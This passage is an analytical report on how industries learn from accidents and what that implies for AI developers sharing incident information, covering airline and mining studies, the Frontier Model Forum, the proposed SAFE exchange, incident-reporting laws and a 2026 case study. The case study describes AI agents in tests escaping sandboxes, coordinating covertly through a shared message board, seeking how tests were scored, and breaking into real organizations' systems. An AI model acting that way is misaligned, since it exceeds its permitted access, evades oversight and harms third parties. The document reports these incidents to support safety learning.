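The airlines that seemed to learn least from the industry also had the worst safety records. Haunschild and Sullivan split their sample in half by how varied each airline's fleet was. The airlines with less varied fleets had 7.42 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, against 2.82 for the others. They were usually smaller, though Southwest, which flew only one type of plane, was an exception. This counts against the claim that sharing can fully offset growth, because new AI developers are also likely to be small and inexperienced.

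Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that these airlines didn't learn because regulators put more pressure on airlines with varied fleets, which probably also had better access to information and more staff to analyse it. If the problem was too few staff, a body that does the analysis for everyone, as INPO does for nuclear plants, could help small AI developers most of all, but it wouldn't if the lessons didn't fit the airlines' operations.

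Some evidence from nuclear power suggests that lessons spread most easily between reactors of the same design or on the same site. Lester and McCabe (1993), in *The Effect of Industrial Structure on Learning by Doing in Nuclear Power*, compared the United States, where utilities ran several types of reactor and often had only one at a site, with France, where designs were highly standardized and most sites had several reactors. They found that experience improved performance in both countries, but that American plants performed considerably worse because their reactors were more varied and isolated. However, they measured how well plants operated, not how often they had accidents, and France differed in other ways, including having one national utility.

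Firms that use the same equipment don't always learn from each other. British Airways and Air France were the only airlines flying Concorde when one of Air France's crashed in 2000. Investigators found that British Airways had recommended changes to the plane's water deflector in 1995, and that Air France had not made them.

Haunschild and Sullivan found that airlines improved more if their own past accidents and incidents had many different causes. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of causes was associated with about 1.7 fewer accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, or roughly 40% of the average. An airline executive told them that one of the airline's pilots had taken off without removing ice from the plane, and one of its maintenance crews had forgotten to replace the covers on two engines. The airline could have blamed the pilot and the crew separately, but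 when it looked at both accidents together, it realized that its emphasis on leaving on time had made everyone hurry.

A shared collection of AI incidents would be much more varied than any one developer's records, so it might reveal this kind of underlying cause. But the finding concerns variety in an airline's own accidents, and it held mainly for airlines with less varied fleets. The study did not test whether reading about varied accidents elsewhere has the same effect.

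### Near misses teach less than disasters

Minor accidents at coal mines had a much smaller effect than fatal ones. Madsen found that a minor accident made a fatal one at the same mine 7% less likely over the next year, after which the effect disappeared. If such effects compounded, 26 minor accidents would match the 85% fall after one fatal accident. Many mines probably have that many minor accidents for each fatal one, so the combined effect could still be large.

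Airlines learned from near misses only when the danger was obvious, according to Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley. Madsen said in The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016) that airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry does, but that the ones considered benign might be "slipping through the cracks". Crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68% of commercial flights, according to research cited by The Enterprise.

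A good outcome can hide a near miss, as happened with the space shuttle. University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) describes a flight of the shuttle Atlantis on which a piece of insulation broke off and damaged a booster. The mission succeeded, and NASA did little to follow up. In early 2003, NASA lost the shuttle Columbia and its crew of seven after another piece of insulation broke off during launch. That loss led to a major investigation, which recommended 29 changes.

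The example comes from Vinit Desai, who had studied the same problem statistically. In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) used records of orbital launches worldwide from 1957 to 2004 to compare the effects of past successes and failures. They found that organizations learned more from failures, and they found little significant learning from successes. An organization that records a near miss as a success will therefore probably learn little from it.

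A reporting system could help here if its staff look for danger in events that ended well, as NASA's aviation analysts do. AI developers have few serious accidents to learn from, so they would need this more than airlines do.

### How long the lessons last

At coal mines, the benefit of a fatal accident was gone after about five years. Madsen had expected people to remember longer. He points out that 37% of the industry's workers leave their jobs each year. If everyone is equally likely to leave, only about one in ten of the mine's workers at the time of the accident will still be there five years later.

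Airlines' lessons seem to fade as well. Haunschild and Sullivan's model fitted better when it counted only accidents and incidents from the previous three years, with the oldest weighted a third as much as the newest, than when it counted everything since 1983. In the launch industry, knowledge from failures lasted for years and faded more slowly than knowledge from successes. Desai and Madsen returned to launch vehicles in *Take Your Time?* (2022) to examine how the timing of an organization's activities affects what it learns.

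Neither learning model described earlier allows for forgetting. Suppose that in the fault model, with perfect sharing, each correction lapses after five years and the fault returns at every developer. As in the earlier example, there are ten common faults, and each causes accidents at a rate of 0.05 a year at each developer that has it.

With 20 developers, each fault would then take an average of one year to cause an accident, and five safe years would follow. Each fault would cause one accident every six years, so all ten would cause 1.7 a year. With five developers, the average wait would be four years, so there would be 1.1 accidents a year. Growth from 5 developers to 20 would therefore raise the total by 50%, whereas without sharing the total would quadruple, from 2 a year to 8.

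So forgetting doesn't remove the advantage of sharing, but accidents never stop, because the industry has to relearn each lesson. INPO's repeated inspections might slow the forgetting by checking that corrections are still in place, though the mining and airline studies can't show by how much.

### Other explanations for the same results

Firms may become safer at the same time without learning from each other. Haunschild and Sullivan reproduce accident rates for eleven large airlines from the late 1950s to the mid-1980s. All eleven rates fell, by between 41% and 97%. The airlines may have learned from each other's crashes, but they also bought better aircraft and had to follow new rules. Haunschild and Sullivan use the total distance flown by all airlines as their measure of industry experience, and acknowledge that it probably reflects technology and regulation as well as learning. Because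 this total rises every year, anything else that makes flying safer over time will seem to be an effect of experience. The number of recent accidents at other firms is a better measure because it can fall as well as rise.

Regulation is harder to rule out, because it often follows accidents. In the coal study, the benefit to other mines grew stronger three or four years after an accident, probably because of tighter regulation, and then tapered off. Dahlin and Baum's *My Accident or Yours?*, a later study of American freight railroads, distinguishes three ways a railroad can learn from accidents elsewhere. It can copy what another railroad did after an accident, adopt the recommendations of an outside body that investigated it, or comply with rules that regulators introduced after studying accidents across the industry. A single estimate of c₂ combines all three. AI developers that shared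 incidents voluntarily, with no regulator to act on them, might get only part of the benefit.

Regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually bad results to improve by themselves, mostly affects estimates of how much firms learn from their own accidents. For example, a mine whose true risk is always one fatal accident in 250 years might happen to have one during a 24-year study. Its average over the study would be one in 24 years, about ten times its true risk. A researcher who compared its later risk with that average would think it had become about 90% safer, although nobody there had learned anything. Regression to the mean can't easily explain why the benefit at coal mines disappeared after five years, since a mine that was merely unlucky would look just as safe in year ten as in year two.

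Estimates of learning from other firms are less exposed to this problem, because researchers don't select the other mines for having had a bad year. But a boom in demand could make every mine hurry and cause more accidents across the industry. Accidents would then fall everywhere when the boom ended, which could look like firms learning from each other.

Changes in reporting can also distort the results. Haunschild and Sullivan started their study in 1983 because the rules for reporting accidents changed that year. In 1984 a new computer system at the FAA substantially increased the number of incidents reported, so they also analysed accidents and incidents separately, and got similar results. A problem would remain if an accident changed what people report. Frightened staff might hide minor incidents, making safety seem to improve, or report more of them, hiding a real improvement.

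The most serious criticism is that the standard method can indicate learning where none occurred. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* tests a common version of the regression, which uses an organization's total successes and total failures so far to predict whether its next attempt will fail. The researchers simulated 1,000 attempts, each with a 1% chance of failure regardless of earlier results. The regression still indicated that past failures made future ones less likely, and the result was statistically significant.

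To see why, suppose we sort the attempts by how many failures came before them. Each complete group is a run of successes that ends with a failure, so the failure comes when the count of past successes is highest for that group. Past successes therefore seem to make failure more likely. The overall failure rate doesn't rise, however, so the statistical model offsets this effect by estimating that past failures make failure less likely. Running totals also drift over time in a way that ordinary significance tests don't allow for, so chance patterns pass the tests much too often.

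The researchers then tried the method on American liver transplants, counting a patient's death within a day as a failure. The real data showed apparent learning, but only about half as much as random data did. When they looked instead at whether a death affected the next few operations, they found no direct evidence of learning. If anything, a death made another death in the next operation slightly more likely.

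*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists the airline study by Haunschild and Sullivan, the railroad study by Baum and Dahlin and the launch study by Madsen and Desai among those that used similar models. It doesn't show that these studies are wrong, because each differs from the standard model in ways that may reduce the problem. For example, Haunschild and Sullivan counted accidents over three years instead of keeping a running total, which is close to what the paper recommends. The trick with the groups also depends on an organization's own results, so it doesn't apply directly to other firms' accidents. I have more confidence in the finding that firms respond to each other's accidents than in any estimate of how much they respond.

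### What the learning models still need

The coal study gives a rough comparison for s, the share of other developers' experience that reaches each developer in the smooth-curve model. An accident at another mine had about a thirtieth of the effect of an accident at the mine itself, well below the 0.2 used for s earlier. But s applies to years of experience, not accidents, so this is at most a hint that s may be low without a formal sharing scheme.

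The studies provide less evidence about the fault model. Lester and McCabe's comparison suggests that the share of faults that firms have in common matters, but it doesn't show how large that share is. Madsen's results suggest that regulation can take three or four years to have its full effect, which is a long correction delay, but they don't show how quickly firms correct a particular fault. None of the studies estimates how often new faults appear.

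One finding raises doubts about whether firms correct faults after accidents at all. Haunschild and Sullivan sorted causes into 23 types and checked whether an airline that had more errors of one type later had fewer of that type. This happened only when the accidents had a single cause. The types were broad, though, so an airline could have corrected a specific fault, such as a misleading checklist, without noticeably changing its total for pilot error.

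A formal incident-sharing scheme could do better than these studies suggest, because it could pass on incidents that outsiders never hear about. *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* points out that firms learning from others usually see too few failures, since failed firms disappear and the business press prefers to write about successful ones. But serious accidents often make the news anyway, so a scheme might add little to what firms already learn from them.

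Comparing a scheme's members with similar firms that stayed out is one way to measure its effect. The chemical industry's voluntary safety programme allows this comparison, although it covered much more than incident sharing.

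## What safety information do AI developers share?

Six of the largest AI developers agreed in March 2025 to share safety information with each other, but their agreement mostly covers attackers and dangerous capabilities rather than accidents. After AI agents escaped test environments and broke into other companies' computers in 2026, companies and governments proposed several schemes that would also cover accidents. These were still plans and promises in early December 2026. California and the European Union already require developers to report some serious incidents, and New York and Illinois will from January 2027. But those reports go to governments, and no system reliably passes the lessons on to other developers.

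### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a voluntary agreement among all the Forum's members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) to share three kinds of information. Vulnerabilities are weaknesses that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended function, such as a jailbreak that also works on other companies' models. Threats are attempts to break into models or manipulate them, and members can tell each other who the attackers are and how they work. Capabilities of concern are things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, hacking computers or acting autonomously.

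Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information they receive for only nine purposes, all related to safety or security. These include detecting threats, testing models, improving safeguards, planning for incidents and fixing weaknesses in a company's own systems. If Microsoft learns of a jailbreak from Anthropic, it can generate training data that teaches its own models to resist the jailbreak, but it can't use the information to make its models better at writing code. This limit probably makes it easier for a company to tell its competitors about a weakness, because they can't openly use the information to build a better product.

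The Forum started with the simpler step of helping to notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published reports on how people were misusing its models. These publications were already public, so the Forum's contribution was to make sure the relevant researchers saw them.

Developers also have a commercial reason to share information about distillation, in which a company trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some companies do this with competitors' models without permission. News reports in April 2026 described developers exchanging information about this kind of copying. In June the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that the Forum considers distillation dangerous because it transfers a model's capabilities but not the safeguards around it (Meserole, 2026,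 *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

Meserole was worried about misuse, but the same gap matters for accidents. A newcomer that copies a strong model gets an agent capable of causing a serious accident, without the precautions the original developer learned to take. An exchange that helps stop copying might therefore reduce the total accident rate, though by holding newcomers back rather than by teaching them anything.

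### Would it cover a developer's own accidents?

Suppose a developer is testing an agent in an environment that should be cut off from the internet, but somebody has set it up wrongly. The agent gets out, tries a few passwords on another company's server and gives up. This is a near miss, and any developer that runs similar tests would want to hear about it.

The Forum's three categories don't fit this case well. The agent's behaviour may show a worrying ability to hack or act autonomously, so the developer could share it as a capability of concern. If a bug in the testing software let the agent out, the developer might call the bug a vulnerability, although the Forum describes vulnerabilities as flaws that affect models. But the wrong setting, the unwatched alarm and the hour it took to stop the agent don't clearly fit any category, though an INPO team investigating a near miss at a nuclear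 plant would ask about them.

The agreement's nine permitted uses would allow another member to act on the lesson. But members aren't asked to share it, so the developer would have to volunteer an embarrassing story to its competitors.

The Forum deliberately kept the scope narrow. It argues that a short list of well-defined risks lets it bring together the teams that work on each one, and that members will keep taking part if what they receive is useful. That's a reasonable way to start, but the Forum's channel has no category for near misses, even though the Forum argues in its May 2026 brief that voluntary channels are generally the best place for them. The Forum says it wants to refine the arrangement over time, so it could add that category.

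### What the Forum says it has achieved

By February 2026, members had shared information of all three kinds, according to the Frontier Model Forum's progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. Examples range from collections of jailbreaks to improved safety protocols. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance on how models should answer biology and hacking questions that could have a harmless or harmful purpose, along with datasets for testing the models. In May, the Forum said that the sharing had led to concrete improvements at member companies.

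None of these accounts includes numbers. The Forum hasn't said how many items members have shared, how many led another company to change something, or how long the changes took. NASA publishes how many reports it receives from aviation workers each month and how many alerts it sends. Such counts wouldn't prove that anyone became safer, but the Forum could also record how many days pass before each jailbreak a member shares stops working at all six companies. The average would directly measure the correction delay, and publishing it wouldn't reveal any of the jailbreaks.

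Sharing among six companies also does little for the rest of the industry. In the earlier fault model with ten common faults, perfect sharing among all 20 developers cuts their accidents over ten years from about 79 to ten. If only six share perfectly, those six have 9.5 accidents and the other 14, which receive no reports, have 55. The total of about 65 is only 18% lower than with no sharing. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier companies, but it hasn't named any.

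Meserole told the subcommittee that policymakers should build on channels like this one instead of creating new ones, because trust takes time to build. A different group proposed a new channel two months later.

### A proposed exchange for incidents with AI agents

The Open Secure AI Alliance is a coalition of more than 120 organizations, including the chipmaker Nvidia and the security company CrowdStrike. On August 4, 2026, it published a draft plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would collect reports of incidents involving AI agents and identify lessons for others. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names NASA's aviation reporting system as a model. Like that system, SAFE would keep reports confidential, without trying to assign blame.

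The draft covers a developer's own accidents much better than the Forum's agreement does. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report an incident if an AI system gets into someone else's system without authorization, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it shouldn't be. They would also have to report certain near misses. The agent that tried a few passwords and gave up would probably qualify, even if it had mistaken the server for part of the test.

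After an incident, a member would have to meet several deadlines:

- It would tell affected organizations as soon as possible. Cybersecurity Dive adds that customers would have to hear within 72 hours if their data might have been exposed.
- It would send SAFE a confidential report within four business days.
- It would publish a preliminary account of the facts within 30 days, where appropriate.
- It would say what it had done to fix the problem within 90 days.

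Four business days is slightly shorter than the six INPO allows nuclear plants for the most urgent events. The 90-day deadline could matter more, because in the fault model, shortening the correction delay from a year to 90 days would reduce repeat accidents among 20 developers from 9.5 to 2.3. But that deadline applies to the company that had the incident, and the published summaries of the draft mention no deadline for the other 19, where the repeats would happen.

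Members would also have to preserve evidence, including the agent's instructions, a record of each step it took, and the permissions and passwords it used. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia executive, compared the software that runs an agent to an aircraft's flight recorder, because it can monitor everything the agent does. With such records, AI developers could avoid the problem at Washington National airport, where voluntary reports missed most of the close encounters. A developer that keeps complete logs can search them for every attempt by an agent to leave a test environment, including those nobody noticed at the time.

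SAFE would then look for recurring failures and recommend ways to prevent them. Where possible, it would publish tests and detection rules that other organizations could run. A developer could learn from a test that it has the same fault, even if the original incident looks nothing like its own work. That might help where a written account fails, as it apparently did after the flood at Blayais.

Some security specialists think near misses would be the most valuable information to share. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says the usual system for disclosing software flaws doesn't suit agents, because there may be no patch to install when an agent uses access it shouldn't have had (quoted in Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). And when an agent tests a boundary and fails, the incident doesn't make the news, so other companies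 never hear about it.

The draft has no formal safe harbour, meaning a legal promise that nobody will use a report to punish the company that filed it. The alliance is counting on security companies' existing habit of sharing information about attacks, and an Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been very little pushback. But companies find it harder to disclose their own mistakes than to share information about someone else's attack.

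A bigger problem is that OpenAI and Anthropic did not belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance when it published its SAFE plan, although their agents had caused the incidents that prompted it. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models that OpenAI's agents had hacked the month before, helped write the draft. The alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* presents SAFE as a request for comments, not a working service.

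### A standards body and two international plans

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning their own standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which has a confusingly similar abbreviation. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that the world's biggest AI companies were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight.

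The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) would set standards for testing models before release, certifying outside auditors and reporting incidents. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes SAFA as modeled on FINRA, the private organization that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA can fine brokers and bar them from the industry. Nobody has said whether SAFA would have similar powers.

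A reporting standard would make developers' accounts of their incidents easier to compare, but it wouldn't by itself send the lessons to anyone. It's also unclear who would have to follow it. According to *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of The Information's report, SAFA's founders don't expect Meta or many developers of open models to be part of the first round of assessments. SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models reached a capability threshold, which SAFA itself would set. Some people in the industry worry that the founders could use this to keep competitors out.

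Governments have made proposals too. On November 9, leaders of six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call, a declaration that France organized. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) describes progress on incident reporting as urgent. President Macron named faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents as one of three priorities from the talks (Open Magazine, *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*).

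Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are among the companies that signed the declaration, and others can still join, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the declaration lacks a means of enforcement. The declaration also sets no deadlines. Even a prompt alert may not prevent another accident, as the second 737 MAX crash showed.

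Singapore's plan is closer to real incident sharing, but between countries. On October 28, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed a pilot in which interested countries would agree on incident categories and what information to share, then test secure ways to exchange it. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), Wong wants the pilot to include near misses that fall below the thresholds in current laws. He also pointed out that most safety information about frontier models comes from their developers, although businesses and governments that use the models also encounter serious failures. Even if the pilot goes ahead, each country would still have to pass the lessons on to its own developers.

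A developer can also publish what went wrong. In September OpenAI introduced a framework for investigating and disclosing cases where its models behave in ways it didn't intend, and released six reports. Publication reaches every developer, including newcomers that don't belong to an industry group, but the company decides what to leave out.

### What the law requires developers to report

California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. From 2027, the office must write an anonymized summary of these incidents each year for the governor and legislature. Other developers might learn from the summary, but it would possibly arrive a year late and lack the details they need to check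 their own systems.

New York's RAISE Act will require faster reporting. From January 1, 2027, large developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), and a first violation can cost them up to $1 million. The law applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it would exempt many newcomers, which may be the developers most likely to have accidents. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require large developers to have annual independent audits, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor could perhaps check whether a developer had corrected an earlier failure, much as INPO's teams do at nuclear plants.

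The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice gives developers that follow it two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

These rules have already missed an important case. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but GovAI points out that EU rules did not require anyone outside the company to investigate. The agent that tried a few passwords and gave up would be even less likely to trigger a report. It did no harm and didn't deceive its developer, so the incident would meet neither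 the EU's definition nor California's.

GovAI's brief makes seven recommendations to fill the gaps. Laws would cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, testing or internal use. Independent investigators would examine the most serious cases. To make that possible, developers would have to preserve specified data, and it would have to be easier to tell whose agent was responsible. Regulators would try out safe harbours to encourage early and frank reports. Finally, developers would have to plan corrections, someone would check that they had made them, and the lessons would go to the rest of the industry.

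The last recommendation is the most relevant to whether sharing can offset growth, because it would add the follow-up that was missing after the warning from Ignalina. The other six would mostly give a regulator more information.

### Should developers have to report near misses?

GovAI wants the law to require developers to report near misses, while the Forum wants to limit mandatory reports to incidents above a clear threshold and have near misses reported through voluntary channels.

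The Forum argues that if the law covers every anomaly and false alarm, the authorities will receive so many reports that they may overlook the important ones. It expects developers to interpret a vague definition differently, which would make their reports impossible to compare. It also argues that companies will tell each other less about problems if doing so can create a duty to report them to the government, so it recommends keeping sharing between companies separate from reporting to the government. Finally, it warns against deadlines so short that a developer has to explain an incident before understanding it.

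The Forum represents companies that would have to obey these laws, so it has an interest in keeping them narrow. Still, experience in aviation partly supports its position, because people have been more willing to report their mistakes to NASA than to the FAA. But NASA handles thousands of reports a month, so a large number isn't necessarily a problem if enough experts read them.

The nuclear industry does something in between. Plants must report near misses to INPO, an industry body, as well as to the regulator. SAFE would work roughly this way if developers joined it. The nuclear approach looks like a better model for AI than either the Forum's or GovAI's proposal alone, because purely voluntary sharing lets a developer withhold its most embarrassing near misses, and a report to a regulator may never reach other developers. It depends on developers having a strong reason to join and stay,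 as American nuclear operators did.

Wei and Heim offer a way to compare such schemes. They list seven choices that anyone designing one has to make:

- whether the aim is to learn or to hold someone responsible
- who sends reports and who receives them
- whether the reports concern safety, people's rights or security
- how close to actual harm an event must come
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory
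- who knows the reporter's identity
- what the recipient does with a report, such as share it, publish it or start an audit

The fourth choice has more than two options. In the earlier example, the wrong setting in the test environment is a hazard. It becomes what Wei and Heim call a situation when somebody runs an agent there, and a near miss when the agent gets out and tries the passwords. It would have become a harm event if the agent had got into the server and damaged it. A scheme that accepts reports of hazards, rather than waiting for harm, can pass on a lesson before any agent has escaped.

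Wei and Heim recommend separate systems for learning and accountability, which is close to the Forum's view, but they also argue for collecting reports from many kinds of people. According to one estimate they cite, the FAA receives reports of 91% of collisions between airliners and wildlife. At least ten other reporting systems add to the main one, and air traffic staff supply 7% of the reports. Information about AI incidents is also likely to be scattered among developers, cloud companies, customers and victims. Public databases of AI incidents already accept reports from anyone, but Wei and Heim find that these reports often lack the detail needed to learn from an incident, and that the industry contributes little.

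The table compares the four most relevant schemes. The Forum has announced no inspections or sanctions like INPO's, and no protection from penalties like that of NASA's ASRS. The SAFE draft doesn't appear to include any of these either.

| | INPO (nuclear) | ASRS (aviation) | Frontier Model Forum | SAFE (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events covered | Equipment failures and operating mistakes at plants | Mistakes and hazards that aviation workers notice | Vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern | Unauthorized access, data exposure and similar incidents with AI agents |
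| Near misses | Yes | Yes | No separate category | Some |
| Who receives reports | INPO and its members | NASA, which alerts whoever can fix the problem | Other member companies | SAFE and affected organizations |
| Protection | Confidentiality | Anonymity, and usually a waiver of FAA penalties | Confidentiality and limits on use | Confidentiality, but no safe harbour |
| Inspection | About every two years | None | None announced | None announced, but members report on their fixes |
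| Sanctions | Worse ratings, higher insurance premiums, suspension | None | None announced | None announced |
| Publication | Very little | Anonymous reports and a monthly bulletin | General guidance, no incident reports or counts | Preliminary accounts where appropriate, and recommendations |

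## What did the AI incidents of 2026 show about learning between developers?

In July 2026, one AI developer learned from another's incident within days, without any formal sharing scheme. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own test records, and by the next day it had found three incidents in which its models had broken into other organizations' systems. The search also exposed a fault at an outside testing company that at least four developers had used.

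So one developer's incident can help another discover incidents of its own. There is some evidence that developers corrected faults as a result, but very little that these corrections prevented new incidents.

### What happened at OpenAI

OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to test the full extent of its models' hacking ability. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with each other. But they found a way to leave messages in software that their test environments shared, and then used flaws in that software to get online. An independent investigation by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations, found that roughly 1,200 agents used this message board and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).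 The agents seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

OpenAI failed to share a near miss within its own company. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams noticed an agent using the message board and some unauthorized internet access in late May. When the shared software broke down in early July, the leaders who handled the problem didn't know about the message board. As a first correction, staff closed a route they knew about and rebuilt the software, then resumed the tests. But by July 8 the agents had found another way online, and within days they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

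### How Anthropic found its own incidents

Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet and found six in which a model had broken into a real organization's systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Four of the six runs were one incident, in which the model attacked a company whose web address matched the name of the test's fictional target. In the second incident, a model uploaded malicious code to a public software library, and 15 real computers ran it. In the third, the model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. By July 30, Anthropic had reached two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

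The dates below come from the two companies' accounts, including a later Anthropic assessment and an August 4 post by OpenAI (2026) about incidents at outside testers.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | A Claude model breaks into outside systems during a test, and nobody notices |
| April | The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic will report in July |
| May 12 | An OpenAI agent leaves the first message on the message board |
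| Late May | An OpenAI team notices message board activity and unauthorized internet access |
| July 10–13 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| July 19–21 | OpenAI gets a security alert, connects it to Hugging Face and discloses its role |
| July 23–24 | Anthropic starts its search, stops its hacking tests and finds three incidents |
| July 27 | Anthropic notifies the testing company, Irregular, and the affected organizations |
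| July 29 | Irregular tells OpenAI about an incident involving OpenAI's models |
| July 30 | Anthropic publishes its findings |
| August | Anthropic finds the January incident |

About six months passed between the January incident and the day Anthropic stopped its hacking tests. Only the last two days came after OpenAI's disclosure, so for most of the delay nobody knew there was anything to correct. Every developer that used the same testing company could have learned from the January incident, but developers can't share an incident that nobody has noticed. Anthropic missed it even when it searched in July, because it overlooked some tests that had internet access. Anthropic found these tests in August while gathering records for METR.

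### Did the two companies have the same fault?

OpenAI's agents got online by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw to get out of a closed environment, while Anthropic's models used an internet connection that somebody had left open by mistake. The law firm Lowenstein warns that treating these events as the same failure will lead to the wrong fixes.

But the incidents had a lot in common. Both companies had turned off safeguards that protect their released models, and neither was watching the tests closely enough to stop the agents. At both companies, agents that couldn't solve a task as intended looked for another way. At OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. At Anthropic, two of the three incidents began when a model couldn't reach its fictional target.

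Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because its models had been told they had no internet access and repeatedly described real systems as part of a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. When its researchers reran parts of the malicious-code incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

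Anthropic found its three incidents because it looked for any case where Claude had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. If it had checked only for the software flaw that OpenAI's agents used, it would probably have missed all three. TEPCO would have needed to look at the flood at Blayais just as broadly to see that its lessons applied to Fukushima.

### One fault at a shared supplier

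All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by Irregular, a start-up that several leading developers hire to test their models. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic told its models they had no internet access, but Irregular's test environment gave them access. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Meta soon disclosed similar incidents at Irregular. Google did the same in September.

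Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the incidents disclosed after Anthropic's to a single test scenario. Irregular had invented a company name for it without realizing it matched a real web address. The name match can't explain all of Anthropic's incidents, which involved different scenarios, but the open internet connection can. Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Ordinary monitoring tools helped little because they flag almost everything in a hacking test as suspicious.

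This is close to the best case for incident sharing in the fault model. Several developers were exposed to the same fault, and Irregular could correct it for all of them by changing its own environment. If new developers hire the same few testing companies, they will have more faults like this in common. But a mistake at one of those companies could cause accidents at many developers before anyone notices.

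### Did public or private sharing do the work?

Public disclosure, followed by private warnings, helped developers learn of more incidents. Anthropic says it began its search in response to OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic told Irregular what it had found, and two days later Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also broken into a real website during one of Irregular's tests. OpenAI learned of this incident eight days after it had warned the rest of the industry.

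Neither company's July account mentions the Frontier Model Forum, although both belong to it. The Forum may have passed on some details confidentially. But Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were publicly asking for more information three days after OpenAI's disclosure, so they had apparently not learned everything they wanted through private channels.

Google's case illustrates the weakness of keeping incidents private. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a running list of these incidents, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Google's Gemini model broke into three companies' systems in May during tests at Irregular. Google knew by July but confirmed the break-ins only in September, after the newspaper asked. It said they didn't warrant public disclosure because the model caused no harm and stopped each time it determined that the company was real. But other developers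 could have learned from the incidents, including from how the model stopped.

Developers also have good reasons to keep some details private. Anthropic held back most of its records to protect the organizations its models had attacked. Irregular wants companies to agree in advance on how to share this kind of evidence, and a confidential exchange could help with that.

### Which faults did developers correct?

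Both companies have described many corrections. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models until new precautions were in place. It also built a system that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test, ends the test and alerts a person. Anthropic moved its riskiest internal hacking tests to stronger isolation too, and said OpenAI's disclosure had shown that it should strengthen the test environments themselves. Anthropic's own models had not broken out of a sealed environment, so this is a documented case of one developer responding to a weakness revealed by another's incident.

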